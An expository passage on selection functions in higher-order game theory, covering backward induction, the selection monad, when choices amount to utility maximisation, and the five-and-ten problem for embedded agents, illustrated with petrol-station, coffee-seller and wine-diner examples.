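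The theorem doesn't require opponents, or even players. For example, two rounds can be used to make the formula "x and not y" true, with each round choosing true or false for one variable. The selection function for each round returns true if that makes the formula true, and false otherwise. If x is true, the second selection function tests y = true, which makes the formula false, so it returns y = false, which makes the formula true. If x is false, the formula is false whatever y is. The product of the selection functions therefore returns x = true, y = false. Escardó and Oliva identify this as backtracking, the standard technique by which programs search for solutions, and the same expression with other quantifiers finds the shortest path between two points on a map. Because the description covers both market traders and search procedures, it does little to distinguish agents from other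 things.

### Moves that depend on history, and games without a fixed length

In most real games the available moves depend on earlier ones. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player cannot use an occupied square. Escardó and Oliva (2022), in *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types*, handle this by describing the rules as a tree. A tree either is empty, meaning the game is over, or consists of a set of moves and a further tree for each move. They attach a quantifier to every position, so the quantifier may also vary with the history, and prove that the product of selection functions still computes an optimal strategy.

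They wrote all the definitions and proofs in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs, so the proof of the theorem is also a program that plays the games. Noughts and crosses has the outcomes −1, 0 and 1, the quantifiers min and max alternate from move to move, and the optimal outcome is a draw. If the two quantifiers are swapped and the rules and outcome function are left unchanged, each player tries to avoid three in a row, and the optimal outcome is again a draw.

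Games with no fixed length need extra conditions. Escardó and Oliva let the rounds run on for ever and let q assign an outcome to each infinite sequence of moves. They then require that some finite opening part of every sequence already settle its outcome, which is what continuity means here. The game thus always ends, but nobody can say in advance after how many moves. They also require the outcomes to be discrete, as whole numbers are, and all the functions, including the selection functions, to be continuous. Under these conditions there is exactly one infinite product satisfying

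⊗ᵢ εᵢ = ε₀ ⊗ (⊗ᵢ εᵢ₊₁),

and it computes an optimal strategy.

Escardó and Oliva show with an example that the theorem can fail when outcomes are not discrete. Let the moves be whole numbers and the outcome be an infinite list that records every move plus one, so that no finite part of the play settles the whole list. If each player's selection function reads the next player's entry from the outcome, each player names a number one higher than the next player's. The first number would then have to exceed the second by 1, the third by 2 and so on without end, which is impossible for a whole number. A variant of the theorem drops discreteness and instead uses a "clock" that computes from each outcome how many of the opening moves count. This is the version that matches Spector's recursion.

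Infinite products of quantifiers do not always exist. If the quantifier in every round is φ(p) = p(0) + 1, the value of the game at each round would have to be one more than its value at the next, for ever. This φ is also unattainable, because it turns a constant context r into r + 1. Escardó and Oliva prove that attainable quantifiers have a unique attainable infinite product, so an endless chain of goals makes sense when each goal comes with a way of reaching it.

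Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, point out that game-theory textbooks often deny that backward induction works over an infinite horizon. This conflicts less than it seems to with the product of selection functions, because the passage they quote, from Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, is about finding all equilibria, whereas the product finds one. An endlessly repeated game in which every round adds to the payoff also fails the continuity condition, because no finite part of the play determines the total payoff.

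### Selection functions as a monad

In programming and category theory, a monad is a way of enriching values with something extra, such as a record of costs or a set of alternatives. It has one rule for turning a plain value into an enriched one and another for chaining enriched steps together. Escardó and Oliva showed that selection functions form a monad, in which the plain action a becomes the selection function that always returns a.

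Chaining amounts to delegation. Suppose a manager has two assistants who could run the coffee cart, one who always goes where takings are highest and one who always goes to the harbour. On an ordinary weekday the first assistant would go to the market and the second to the harbour, so the manager faces a context in which the assistants are worth £70 and £40. If she maximises, she sends the first, and the cart goes to the market. In symbols, let ε be the manager's selection function and f(d) the selection function of assistant d. In the context p, assistant d would choose g(d) = f(d)(p), and the chained selection function returns

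g(ε(d ↦ p(g(d)))).

A monad must also satisfy laws, which here mean that delegating to someone with a fixed choice adds nothing, and that it does not matter which links in a chain of delegations we combine first. Every monad of this kind has a standard way of pairing two steps, which for selection functions is the product from the petrol game. Backward induction is therefore what chaining choices means once we fix the type (A→B)→A, rather than a device made up for games.

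In the programming language Haskell, once someone has defined the selection monad, a built-in function for running a list of steps computes the iterated product, even for infinite lists. According to the 2022 paper on dependent types, Martín Abadi and Gordon Plotkin have used the monad to give a precise meaning to programs written in terms of choices and their costs or rewards. *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (2025) builds the monad into a language with effect handlers, which let a program request an operation and leave a separate piece of code to carry it out. One of the paper's selection functions is a version of argmin that returns the chosen action together with its loss. For the petrol driver, it would return station 2 and a loss of 5.

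### Sets of actions and random choices

Recording a loss with each action is one example of an added effect. More generally, if M is a suitable monad, the functions of type (A→M B)→M A also form a monad and have their own product. Oliva (2025) took M to be finite sets in one case and probability distributions in the other, in *Non-deterministic and Stochastic Selection Functions*, a talk given in Bath that September on joint work with Escardó.

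With finite sets, an action may have several possible outcomes, and the player returns several actions. Oliva interprets such a player as finding a finite set of moves that contains a good one. The product then returns a finite set of plays that contains a good play. This guarantee is modest, since a player with finitely many moves can meet it by returning all of them.

A game theorist would also want players who return exactly their best actions, ties included, to combine to give exactly the equilibrium plays. Bolt and colleagues prove that this fails. Suppose the petrol owner earns the same on both fuels and doesn't mind which he sells, while the driver still wants a low price. The owner can break his ties in four ways.

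| Price he would charge at station 1 | Price he would charge at station 2 | Driver goes to | Driver pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | station 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | station 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | station 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | station 2 | 5 |

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium the driver may pay 3, 4 or 5, but never 6. But to use argmin in the product, one must first merge the two possible prices at each station into one. An optimistic driver takes the lower price at each station, compares 3 with 4 and goes to station 1. The product then returns the plays that cost 3 and 6, so it wrongly includes the play that costs 6 and misses those that cost 4 and 5. A pessimistic driver takes the higher price at each station, compares 6 with 5 and goes to station 2, so the product misses the play that costs 3.

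No other way of merging solves the problem. Bolt and colleagues show that if the product gives exactly the subgame-perfect plays for every second player and every outcome function, then the first player's selection function must be constant. A driver with a constant selection function would accept the same stations whatever the prices. The problem arises when a later player is indifferent between moves but an earlier player is not. In the cake game, Marie is indifferent when Jeremy cuts at a quarter, but he gets 1¼ cakes whatever she chooses, so her tie doesn't cause the problem.

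The product can compute a weaker kind of solution. Bolt and colleagues call a play rational if each player's move is acceptable under some plausible hypothesis about how later players will behave, even a mistaken one. They give conditions on selection functions under which the product returns exactly these plays. One selection function that meets these conditions keeps the whole set of possible prices at each station and rejects a station only if its lowest price is above the highest price at another. The stations offer {3, 6} and {4, 5}, so the driver rejects neither, and the product returns all four plays. In one of them, he goes to station 1 hoping to pay 3 and ends up paying 6. In longer games, these selection functions give the plays that remain after repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies, which are those that do worse than some alternative whatever happens later.

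Among his work in progress, Oliva reports an Agda proof that if each player's selection function computes all the good moves, the product computes all the optimal plays. This may seem to contradict the theorem of Bolt and colleagues. The slides don't define an optimal play, but the two results are compatible at least when all rounds share one outcome and each quantifier accepts a single value of it, because all the good moves in a round then lead to the same outcome. For example, an owner who maximises the price is indifferent only between fuels that cost the same, so the driver has no reason to care which he sells.

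With probability distributions, the context gives the probability of each outcome for every action, and the player returns the probability of taking each action. Escardó and Oliva had announced in 2022 that they would model "irrational" players this way. In the talk, Oliva uses a probabilistic form of bar recursion to find the opening move with the greatest chance of winning against such players. He was still working on a Haskell program for games with finitely many moves and outcomes.

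In the petrol game, suppose that the owner is careless and sells the more expensive fuel only with probability r. Station 1 then costs 3 + 3r on average and station 2 costs 4 + r, so a driver who minimises the average price goes to station 1 if r is below ½ and to station 2 if r is above ½. But the average is only one way to compare two distributions, and it is not part of the monad. A driver who has exactly 5 and wants the best chance of being able to pay goes to station 2 whenever r is above zero.

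## Which selection functions amount to maximising a utility?

Backward induction works for players with any attainable goals, whether or not they maximise anything. An agent maximises a utility function u: B → ℝ if it accepts exactly the actions whose outcomes have the highest utility. In symbols, ε(p) = argmax(u∘p), where p is the context and u∘p gives the utility of each action's outcome. If an agent only had to accept some of the best actions, every agent would count as a maximiser, because a constant utility makes every action best. The selection functions in this section therefore return the whole set of acceptable actions, as in (A→B)→P(A), and accept at least one action in every context.

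An observer may struggle to identify the set of acceptable options. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) gives the example of someone who eats a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. All three may be acceptable every day, or the diner may be following a single plan for the week. An experimenter can ask people to cross out the options they would not choose, but purchases and ballots don't show which other options were acceptable.

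### Closed selection functions

Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Game Theory*, call a selection function closed if it never accepts one action and rejects another with the same outcome. If the harbour and the station would each bring in £55, a closed coffee seller accepts both or neither. A seller who maximises her takings but always breaks ties in favour of the harbour is not closed. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study people who choose from a list, and give axioms that characterise those who break ties by taking the first or the last of the best options.

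Every agent that maximises a utility on outcomes is closed, because two actions with the same outcome have the same utility, so either both have the highest utility or neither does.

One can test whether ε is closed by listing the outcomes of the actions it accepts in a context, then accepting every action that leads to one of those outcomes. This round trip from actions to outcomes and back never removes an action, but it may add some. For the seller who favours the harbour, it adds the station whenever the two tie for the highest takings. Hedges and colleagues prove that ε is closed exactly when the round trip never adds anything. Any action it adds has the same outcome as one that ε accepts, so a closed ε would have accepted it already. Conversely, the round trip accepts every action that shares an outcome with an accepted one, so if it never adds anything, ε is closed.

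### Context-independence

The menu of a context is the set of outcomes reachable in it. A selection function is context-independent if the outcomes of its accepted actions depend only on the menu. For example, if the harbour and the market swap takings for a day, the menu stays the same, and a maximiser goes to the other place but still takes £70.

An agent that accepts any action with the same outcome as going left is closed but not context-independent. Hedges and colleagues give a less artificial example. A driver is indifferent between three beaches. One highway leads to the first, two to the second and three to the third. She worries about traffic jams, so she heads for the beach with the most routes. If two of the highways to the third beach led to the first instead, she could reach the same beaches but would choose the first.

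An agent that maximises a utility on outcomes is context-independent, since the highest utility on a menu depends only on what is on the menu. The converse needs more work. Let f be a function that takes a menu and returns the outcomes on it that are acceptable. Economists call this a choice function. Hedges and colleagues prove that, when A is at least as large as B, a quantifier φ is context-independent exactly when there is a choice function f with

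φ(p) = f(Im(p)),

where Im(p) is the menu of p.

If φ has this form, it depends only on the menu. Conversely, let S be any menu. Since there are at least as many actions as outcomes, some context has exactly S as its menu. Let f(S) be the value of φ in that context. Because φ is context-independent, it has the same value in every other context with menu S, so the equation holds in every context.

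The size condition ensures that every menu occurs in some context. With two actions and three outcomes, the menu of all three outcomes never occurs. The equation can still hold, but the agent's behaviour doesn't determine f on that menu.

### Consistency across menus

Economists have long studied when choices from menus come from a ranking, under the name of revealed preference. In Border's version, an outcome x is revealed at least as good as y if the agent accepts x from some menu that contains y. If the agent also rejects y from that menu, x is revealed strictly better. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if x is revealed at least as good as y, then y is never revealed strictly better than x.

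For a finite set B of outcomes where every menu occurs, the weak axiom holds exactly when a complete and transitive preference explains all the choices. Border credits the study of this case to Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, among others. It is easy to show that choices explained by such a preference satisfy the axiom. The converse has a short proof. Any two outcomes form a menu, and the agent accepts at least one of them, so the revealed preference is complete. For transitivity, suppose x is revealed to be at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z. The agent must accept something from the menu {x, y, z}. If it accepts z, the axiom requires it to accept y too, and if it accepts y, it must accept x. So it always accepts x, which means x is at least as good as z. Since B is finite, we can define the utility u(b) as the number of outcomes that b is at least as good as.

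The proof uses only menus of two and three outcomes, as Border notes. An agent with three or more actions can face every such menu, however large B is. Two actions are not enough if there are three outcomes. A two-action agent that takes x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z} satisfies the weak axiom, because it never faces all three outcomes at once, but no utility fits its choices.

Together, these results show that when B is finite and A has at least three actions, a selection function maximises a utility on B exactly when it is closed, context-independent and consistent across menus in the sense of the weak axiom. The axiom gives the utility for choices between outcomes, and closedness ensures that the agent accepts every action that leads to a best outcome. None of the three conditions follows from the other two.

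| Coffee seller | Closed | Context-independent | Consistent across menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the most, with ties going to the harbour | no | yes | yes |
| accepts any place that brings in what the harbour does | yes | no | does not apply |
| takes the second-highest amount | yes | yes | no |
| accepts any place that brings in £50, or any place if none does | yes | yes | yes |

The last seller has a fixed threshold, and so maximises a utility of 1 for takings of at least £50 and 0 for anything less. Herbert Simon called this kind of behaviour satisficing, and Hedges and colleagues mention it as a departure from full maximisation. In their own example of satisficing, however, the threshold changes with the context, because the agent accepts any outcome close enough to that of one ideal action. No utility on outcomes describes that agent's choices.

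The criterion does not restrict what the agent wants. In Border's example, someone so afraid of odd numbers that they prefer $2 to $1,001, and $1,001 to $1, still meets it.

With infinitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive preference may have no utility function. Border's example ranks pairs of numbers (x, y) by x and uses y only to break ties. For each x, a utility would have to give (x, 1) a higher value than (x, 0), leaving a gap between the two values. Gaps for different x cannot overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. There are more real numbers than fractions, so no such utility exists. A shopper with this preference who faces ordinary prices spends everything on the first good, just like someone whose utility is x. Whether a utility fits an agent can therefore depend on which contexts the agent meets.

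### Two ways to be inconsistent

Sen split the weak axiom into two conditions, α and β. Under α, an outcome that is acceptable on a menu stays acceptable when other outcomes are removed. Under β, if two outcomes are both acceptable on a menu, adding more outcomes can't make one acceptable and the other not. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state that, for a finite set, a complete preference explains the choices exactly when α and β hold.

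The seller who takes the second-highest amount violates α. Hedges and colleagues describe the same rule with a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. (If all the wines cost the same, we can assume he accepts any of them.) When the wines cost 1, 2 and 3, he orders the one that costs 2. If the wine that costs 3 sells out, he orders the one that costs 1, although the one that costs 2 is still available.

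Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, explain choices like this with several rankings, where each choice is the best available according to at least one of them. When the possible prices are 1, 2 and 3, two rankings are enough for the diner, one with 2 at the top and one with 1 at the top. But a set of rankings that puts each outcome first in one of them fits any rule that picks a single outcome from each menu, so the explanation is informative only when it uses few rankings.

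An agent with incomplete preferences can violate β. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent who prefers one alternative to a second and cannot rank a third against either. Suppose a traveller prefers a week in Cork for £300 to the same week for £350, but cannot compare Cork with Ayr at either price. She accepts any option that she does not know to be worse than another on the menu. She therefore accepts both Ayr and the £350 week in Cork when offered only those two, but rejects the £350 week when the £300 week is added.

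| Menu | Accepts |
|---|---|
| Cork at £300, Cork at £350 | Cork at £300 |
| Cork at £300, Ayr | both |
| Cork at £350, Ayr | both |
| all three | Cork at £300, Ayr |

No utility can represent these preferences, because it would have to give Ayr the same value as both Cork at £300 and Cork at £350, while giving the cheaper week in Cork a higher value than the more expensive one. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) states the condition in terms of strict preference: on a finite set, a utility exists only if, whenever x is not better than y and y is not better than z, x is not better than z. Here Cork at £300 is not better than Ayr, and Ayr is not better than Cork at £350, but Cork at £300 is better than Cork at £350.

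Being unable to compare Ayr with another option does not by itself stop the traveller from maximising a utility. According to *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), any choices that come from accepting the undominated options in a ranking with ties also come from a ranking without ties, in which some options are not comparable. So someone who is indifferent between two outcomes makes the same choices as someone who cannot compare them but ranks both alike against everything else. The traveller's choices do not maximise a utility because Ayr is acceptable alongside each of two other options, but those two are not both acceptable when offered together. People who can compare every pair of options can show the same pattern. For example, Border may be indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms of sugar in a cup of coffee, for every n, but not between one microgram and ten million.

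A family of utility functions can represent some preferences that no single function can. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) describes multi-utility representations, in which x is at least as good as y when every function in the family rates x at least as highly as y. Two functions are enough for the traveller. Both rate the cheaper week in Cork above the more expensive one, but one function rates Ayr above both weeks and the other rates it below both. The number of functions needed measures how complex the preference is. Agents made of several subagents, each with its own utility function, also come up in debates about coherence theorems.

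### Utility on more than outcomes

A selection function that fails the criterion may still maximise a utility that depends on more than the outcome. For example, the utility could also depend on the action, so that the agent maximises u(a, p(a)).

The standard example of a selection function that does not maximise a utility on outcomes is the fixed-point selector, which applies when actions and outcomes are the same set. It accepts the actions a with p(a) = a, and every action if there are none. Hedges and colleagues use it for a judge who only wants to have voted for the winner of a contest. Suppose a pundit who only wants to be right predicts the winner of an election between Ana, Ben and Cat, and the prediction may sway the voters. If Ana will win whatever the pundit says, the only acceptable action is to name Ana, although all three actions have the same outcome. The selector is therefore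 not closed, so it does not maximise any utility on outcomes.

With three candidates, it is not context-independent either.

| Pundit names | Winner in context 1 | Winner in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Ben | Ben | Ana |
| Cat | Ana | Ben |

Ana and Ben are the possible winners in both contexts. In context 1 the pundit can name Ana or Ben and be right, so either winner is acceptable. In context 2 the pundit is right only by naming Ana. With two candidates the selector is context-independent, and it does not amount to maximising a utility only because it is not closed.

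A single utility on pairs deals with all of this. Let u(a, b) = 1 if a = b, and 0 otherwise. The actions with utility 1 are exactly the fixed points. If there are none, the pundit cannot be right, so every action has utility 0 and all are acceptable.

A utility on pairs of action and outcome can also represent habits and scruples. A seller who always goes to the harbour maximises a utility that is 1 for the harbour and 0 elsewhere. Hedges and colleagues describe an honest agent, who takes the most money that legal actions allow, and a less honest one, who considers illegal actions if one of them pays more than some threshold. Suppose the market requires a licence that the seller lacks, and she will trade there only if she takes more than £100. Her utility is then her takings, except that it is −1 if she goes to the market and takes £100 or less.

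The diner fails this test too. In both restaurants below, the first wine costs 1 and the second costs 2, so both offer the same two pairs of wine and price.

| | Price in restaurant 1 | Price in restaurant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First wine | 1 | 1 |
| Second wine | 2 | 2 |
| Third wine | 3 | 1 |
| Accepts | second wine | first or third wine |

In restaurant 1 he takes the second wine at a price of 2 and rejects the first at a price of 1. In restaurant 2 he does the reverse. No utility on wines and prices can rank each of these two pairs above the other. The traveller's choices don't maximise a utility either, for a similar reason. She accepts both Ayr and the dearer week in Cork, but may reject Cork if a third action leads to something different. The same is true of the driver who heads for the beach with the most routes. All three judge an action partly by what the other actions lead to.

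The weak axiom is not enough to identify the selection functions that have a utility on pairs, because every context offers one outcome for each action, so small menus of pairs never occur. Border gives a stronger condition, the congruence axiom, which applies to chains of revealed preferences across several menus. When a chain of pairs leads from x to y, each revealed at least as good as the next, an agent that accepts y from a menu containing x must also accept x. By Marcel Richter's theorem, which Border quotes, this condition is necessary and sufficient for any collection of menus, provided that the agent always accepts something.

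With two actions and two outcomes, take an agent that goes left when both actions lead to the same outcome and right when they differ. Its choices in the four contexts would require

u(left, 0) > u(right, 0) > u(left, 1) > u(right, 1) > u(left, 0),

which is impossible. By contrast, the agent that goes left unless both actions lead to 0 does have a utility on pairs. Set u(left, 1) = 3, u(right, 0) = 2, u(left, 0) = 1 and u(right, 1) = 0, and its behaviour follows in every context. That agent served earlier as an example of one without an evident goal, and a formula of this kind does not give it one.

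The last option, letting the utility depend on both the action and the whole context, works for every selection function. The utility u(a, p) is 1 if ε accepts a in the context p and 0 otherwise, so the actions with the highest utility in p are those that ε accepts. Hedges and colleagues (2018) use the same formula to turn any game between players with selection functions into an ordinary game with payoffs of 1 and 0.

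In the smallest case, we can count how many selection functions each kind of utility excludes. There are four contexts, and an agent may accept left, right or both in each, so there are 3⁴ = 81 selection functions in total.

| Level | Utility depends on | Numbers to specify | Selection functions that maximise one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the outcome | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | the action and its outcome | 4 | 51 |
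| 3 | the action and the whole context | 8 | 81 |

The three at level 1 are the agents that prefer 1, prefer 0 or are indifferent. The 30 that fail at level 2 are those with a circular chain like the one above. None fail at level 3, so calling an agent a utility maximiser in this sense means only that it has a selection function.

### When outcomes are lotteries

Contexts can also lead to lotteries, which give each prize a probability. As Hedges and colleagues point out, B can be a set of probability distributions. A utility on outcomes is then a utility on lotteries, and it can rank them in any way. Expected utility is much more restrictive because it requires a lottery's utility to be the probability-weighted average of the values v(z) of its prizes z.

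Suppose the coffee seller ranks lotteries by the least she could take. That amount is a utility on lotteries, and she maximises it, so she passes at level 1. She prefers a sure £40 to an even chance of £30 or £70. But if a coin toss could cancel either plan and leave her with £20, the least she could take is £20 in both cases, so she is indifferent.

No values v can reproduce this. Her first preference requires

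v(40) > ½v(30) + ½v(70).

Halving both sides and adding ½v(20) gives

½v(40) + ½v(20) > ¼v(30) + ¼v(70) + ½v(20),

so she would still have to prefer the plan with the sure £40. The condition she breaks, called independence, says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change which one is better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that independence, together with completeness, transitivity and a continuity condition, is exactly what expected utility requires.

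Under these conditions, a few numbers determine many choices. If the traveller values Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1, these values are enough to rank every gamble among the three cities. An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam has a value of 0.5. An 80 per cent chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise, has a value of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the traveller prefers it. Without the independence condition, a utility on lotteries could rank these two gambles either way.

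Treating outcomes as lotteries can also show that an odd-looking selection function is sensible once the missing context is included. Suppose each highway to the beaches is blocked with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the driver can switch between highways that lead to the same beach. Her chances of arriving are 90 per cent for the first beach, 99 per cent for the second and 99.9 per cent for the third. If the outcomes are redefined as these chances, she maximises expected utility. Hedges and colleagues accept that the modeller should correct the outcomes in cases like this, where the original set was "truly misconceived".

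### Do selection functions describe goals better?

Hedges and colleagues object to enlarging the set of outcomes just so that a utility function can represent an agent's choices. They draw on Sen, who calls a preference built to mimic a self-imposed rule "a devised construction". Someone who refuses to break the law may end up with an outcome that they do not desire in any ordinary sense, and a utility that ranks it highest misdescribes them. A selection function can directly represent a rule such as "first consider the permitted actions, then take the most money", which the agent can apply in different situations.

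They also have a practical argument. If the outcome of an election is only who wins, a utility on outcomes cannot represent someone who wants to back the winner. The modeller must then either enlarge the set of outcomes, which changes the outcome function for every player, or work out by hand which votes should pay 1 and which should pay 0. Working it out by hand is quick with three voters but slow and error-prone with twenty, and it has to be redone whenever the rules change. It also leaves the modeller to solve the problem that the voter is supposed to solve.

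This argument is weaker than it looks for the fixed-point selector, because the same utility, u(a, b) = 1 if a = b, applies to every election with any number of voters. The agent can compute it from its own action and its context, so the other players' outcomes need not change. The same is true of the honest seller. A utility on outcomes alone fails in these cases, but a utility on pairs (a, b) is a modest and reusable extension.

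For the diner, the argument is much stronger. Hedges and colleagues remark that one could redefine his preferences so that the second most expensive wine ranks highest. That works for one wine list, but no single ranking of prices, or of wines with their prices, works for every list. The utility has to depend on the rest of the menu, for example by assigning 1 to the second-highest price on it and 0 to any other. That utility restates the diner's rule, so one has to know the rule to write it down.

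Defenders of utility can answer that a utility is meant to predict choices. If an agent maximises a utility on three outcomes, its choices from the three menus of two are enough to predict what it will do in every context. Enlarging the outcomes makes prediction harder. A utility on action–outcome pairs needs more observations because it has more values to find, and with a utility on whole contexts, the agent's choice in one context doesn't help predict its choice in another. A selection function without further conditions has the same problem, since it too can select anything in a context nobody has observed. The diner's rule does predict choices in new contexts, but only because it is simple, and the type (A→B)→P(A) does not require simplicity.

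A selection function does not describe how a person reaches a decision, although it is claimed to come closer to this than a utility function does. One diner may order the second most expensive wine out of habit, and another may work out each time that it will impress his guests without ruining him. Both have the same selection function, and Hedges and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish between them. They nevertheless write that the two descriptions of the diner, by selection function and by utility, agree on what he orders but differ in the causal model behind it. Border takes the opposite view of preference, and would say that a brain measurement of "utility" that failed to predict choices was measuring something other than preferences.

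## Beliefs, uncertainty and agents that are part of the world they act on

The coffee seller who expected an ordinary weekday and got rain chose the best place according to her belief, but not according to the facts. In the type (A→B)→A, the context p can map each place to either the outcome she expects there or the outcome she would actually get.

### Belief or fact

The 2022 post that brought selection functions into Wentworth's programme considers both readings. Its author wanted a type that would help people build agents, so an agent had to be a program someone could write.

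On the factual reading, the program's input is how the world works, including whatever the agent has not found out. An agent cannot look this up, so the author split the program into a learning step and a choosing step. The learning step takes a function that scores how well each possible context fits the data, and returns a context. The choosing step applies an ordinary selection function to that context. For the reading to stay factual, the learning step must return how the world actually works, not a good guess. Nobody knows how to write such a step, and without its result nobody could compute the action. The step could easily return an uncertain forecast, but an agent that acts on a forecast is acting on a belief. The author marked the attempt as a failure and kept the belief reading.

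The factual reading still suits an observer who controls the context, such as the experimenters who move the mouse's cheese.

### Uncertain outcomes

To represent an uncertain belief, the author replaces B with ΔB, the set of probability distributions over B. The agent's type becomes (A→ΔB)→A. It takes a forecast, which gives the probability of each outcome for each action, and returns an action. (Oliva's stochastic selection functions take the same input but return a probability for each action.)

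Suppose the coffee seller thinks it will rain with probability r. The market brings in £70 on a dry day and £30 on a wet one, so it averages 70 − 40r, while the station brings in £55 in any weather. If she maximises her average takings, she goes to the market when r is below 3/8 and to the station when it is above.

One could instead take a probability distribution over whole contexts, which gives the type Δ(A→B)→A. The author thought this looked more like a rule for combining many people's opinions. But a single person can also use it, because a distribution over contexts records which outcomes occur together. Suppose there are two pitches and three equally likely kinds of weather, and the seller might hold either of two beliefs about the south pitch.

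| Takings in pounds | Dry | Windy | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, under both beliefs | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| South, under belief 1 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| South, under belief 2 | 60 | 20 | 50 |

The south pitch has the same three possible takings, with the same probabilities, under both beliefs, so the forecast of type A→ΔB is the same. If the seller only wants higher takings than a rival at the other pitch, she should go south under belief 1 and north under belief 2, which gives her a two-in-three chance of succeeding in each case. No function of type (A→ΔB)→A can follow this rule unless the outcomes also record the rival's takings.

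The author also points out that a probability distribution over A is a quantifier of type (A→ℝ)→ℝ, since it takes a function from A to the real numbers and returns its average. Most distributions are unattainable, however, because the average may not be a value the function takes, as with the average of 0 and 1. On a finite set, the only attainable distributions are those that give a single element probability 1, so a modeller who wants uncertainty has to add it to the type.

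### An agent as a pair of selection functions

The forecast has to come from somewhere, and the author proposes that the agent picks it with another selection function. Let F be the set of forecasts, A→ΔB. A loss function gives each forecast a number that is higher the worse it fits the observations, so its type is F→ℝ. The agent then has two parts:

belief part: (F→ℝ)→F

action part: (A→ΔB)→A

The belief part is a selection function, with forecasts in place of actions and losses in place of outcomes. The standard example is argmin, which returns the forecast with the lowest loss. In each round, someone outside the agent supplies a loss function that incorporates the data so far. The belief part returns a forecast, the action part returns an action, and the outcome of that action goes into the next round's loss function.

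Suppose the seller considers only two forecasts, a ¼ and a ½ probability of rain, and starts with ¼. Each day's loss is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. She infers the weather from her takings.

| Day | Forecast | Place | Takings | Total loss of ¼ | Total loss of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¼ | market | 70 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
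| 2 | ¼ | market | 30 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 3 | ½ | station | 55 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

On day 3 she learns nothing, because the station brings in £55 whether or not it rains. The losses stay the same, so she goes to the station on day 4 and every day after that. If it almost never rains, she gives up nearly £15 a day, even though she always uses the forecast that best fits her data and chooses the best place according to it.

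The product of selection functions cannot combine the two parts because it requires them to share a set of outcomes. The author left open whether a cleverer combination exists, and admitted partly reinventing reinforcement learning. The pair also includes a world model by definition, whereas Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to generalise to tasks with many steps must have learned one.

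### An agent inside its world

The seller's forecast has an entry for every place, including those where she will not go. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask how an agent that is part of its world could obtain such entries. Their character Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. He is outside the game and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it, so she cannot store an exact model of it. Her choice is also a fact about that world, and since she makes only one, it is unclear what it means for that choice to be better than the alternatives.

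Argmax takes a function as input, and Emmy "doesn't have a function", so Demski and Garrabrant regard applying argmax to her as a type error. If the context consists of facts, it contains only the row of her table for the action she takes. If it consists of her beliefs, she can fill in the other rows herself, but only by reasoning about what would happen if she did something she will not do.

Their example of how this can go wrong is an agent that wants as much money as possible and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent already knows that it will take the ten, it cannot use ordinary probability to work out what would follow from taking the five. The probability of an outcome given that it takes the five is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that it takes the five, which is 0/0.

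Demski and Garrabrant also give a version that uses logic, in which the agent and the universe are programs and each can refer to the other's code. The universe pays 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

"If I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y."

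If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

The five pays 5 and the ten pays 10. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", and suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten and an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P has a proof, P is true.

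The agent can follow this reasoning too, since it has both programs. Löb's theorem states that a logical system able to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious. The agent has proved nothing false, but the ten looks worthless only because the agent does not take it.

The error is in A→B, the inner arrow of (A→B)→A. The outer arrow works here, because argmax should return the five when given a table in which taking the five leads to 5 and taking the ten leads to 0.

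| Action | What the universe's program pays | Values of x for which "if the agent takes it, it gets x" is true |
|---|---|---|
| five, which the agent takes | 5 | 5 |
| ten, which it does not take | 10 | every value |

A function assigns exactly one outcome to each action. The true "if … then" statements assign every outcome to the action the agent does not take, so they do not define a function. Which of these statements are true also depends on what the agent does, whereas a selection function's context must be fixed before the function selects an action.

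### Attempts at repair

The same trouble can arise without this agent's rule of taking the five as soon as it finds a proof and the ten by default. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that accepts any proof about what the two actions lead to, and takes the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the intended proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the universe's program to do the same thing in a way that is hard to predict, the intended proof becomes longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

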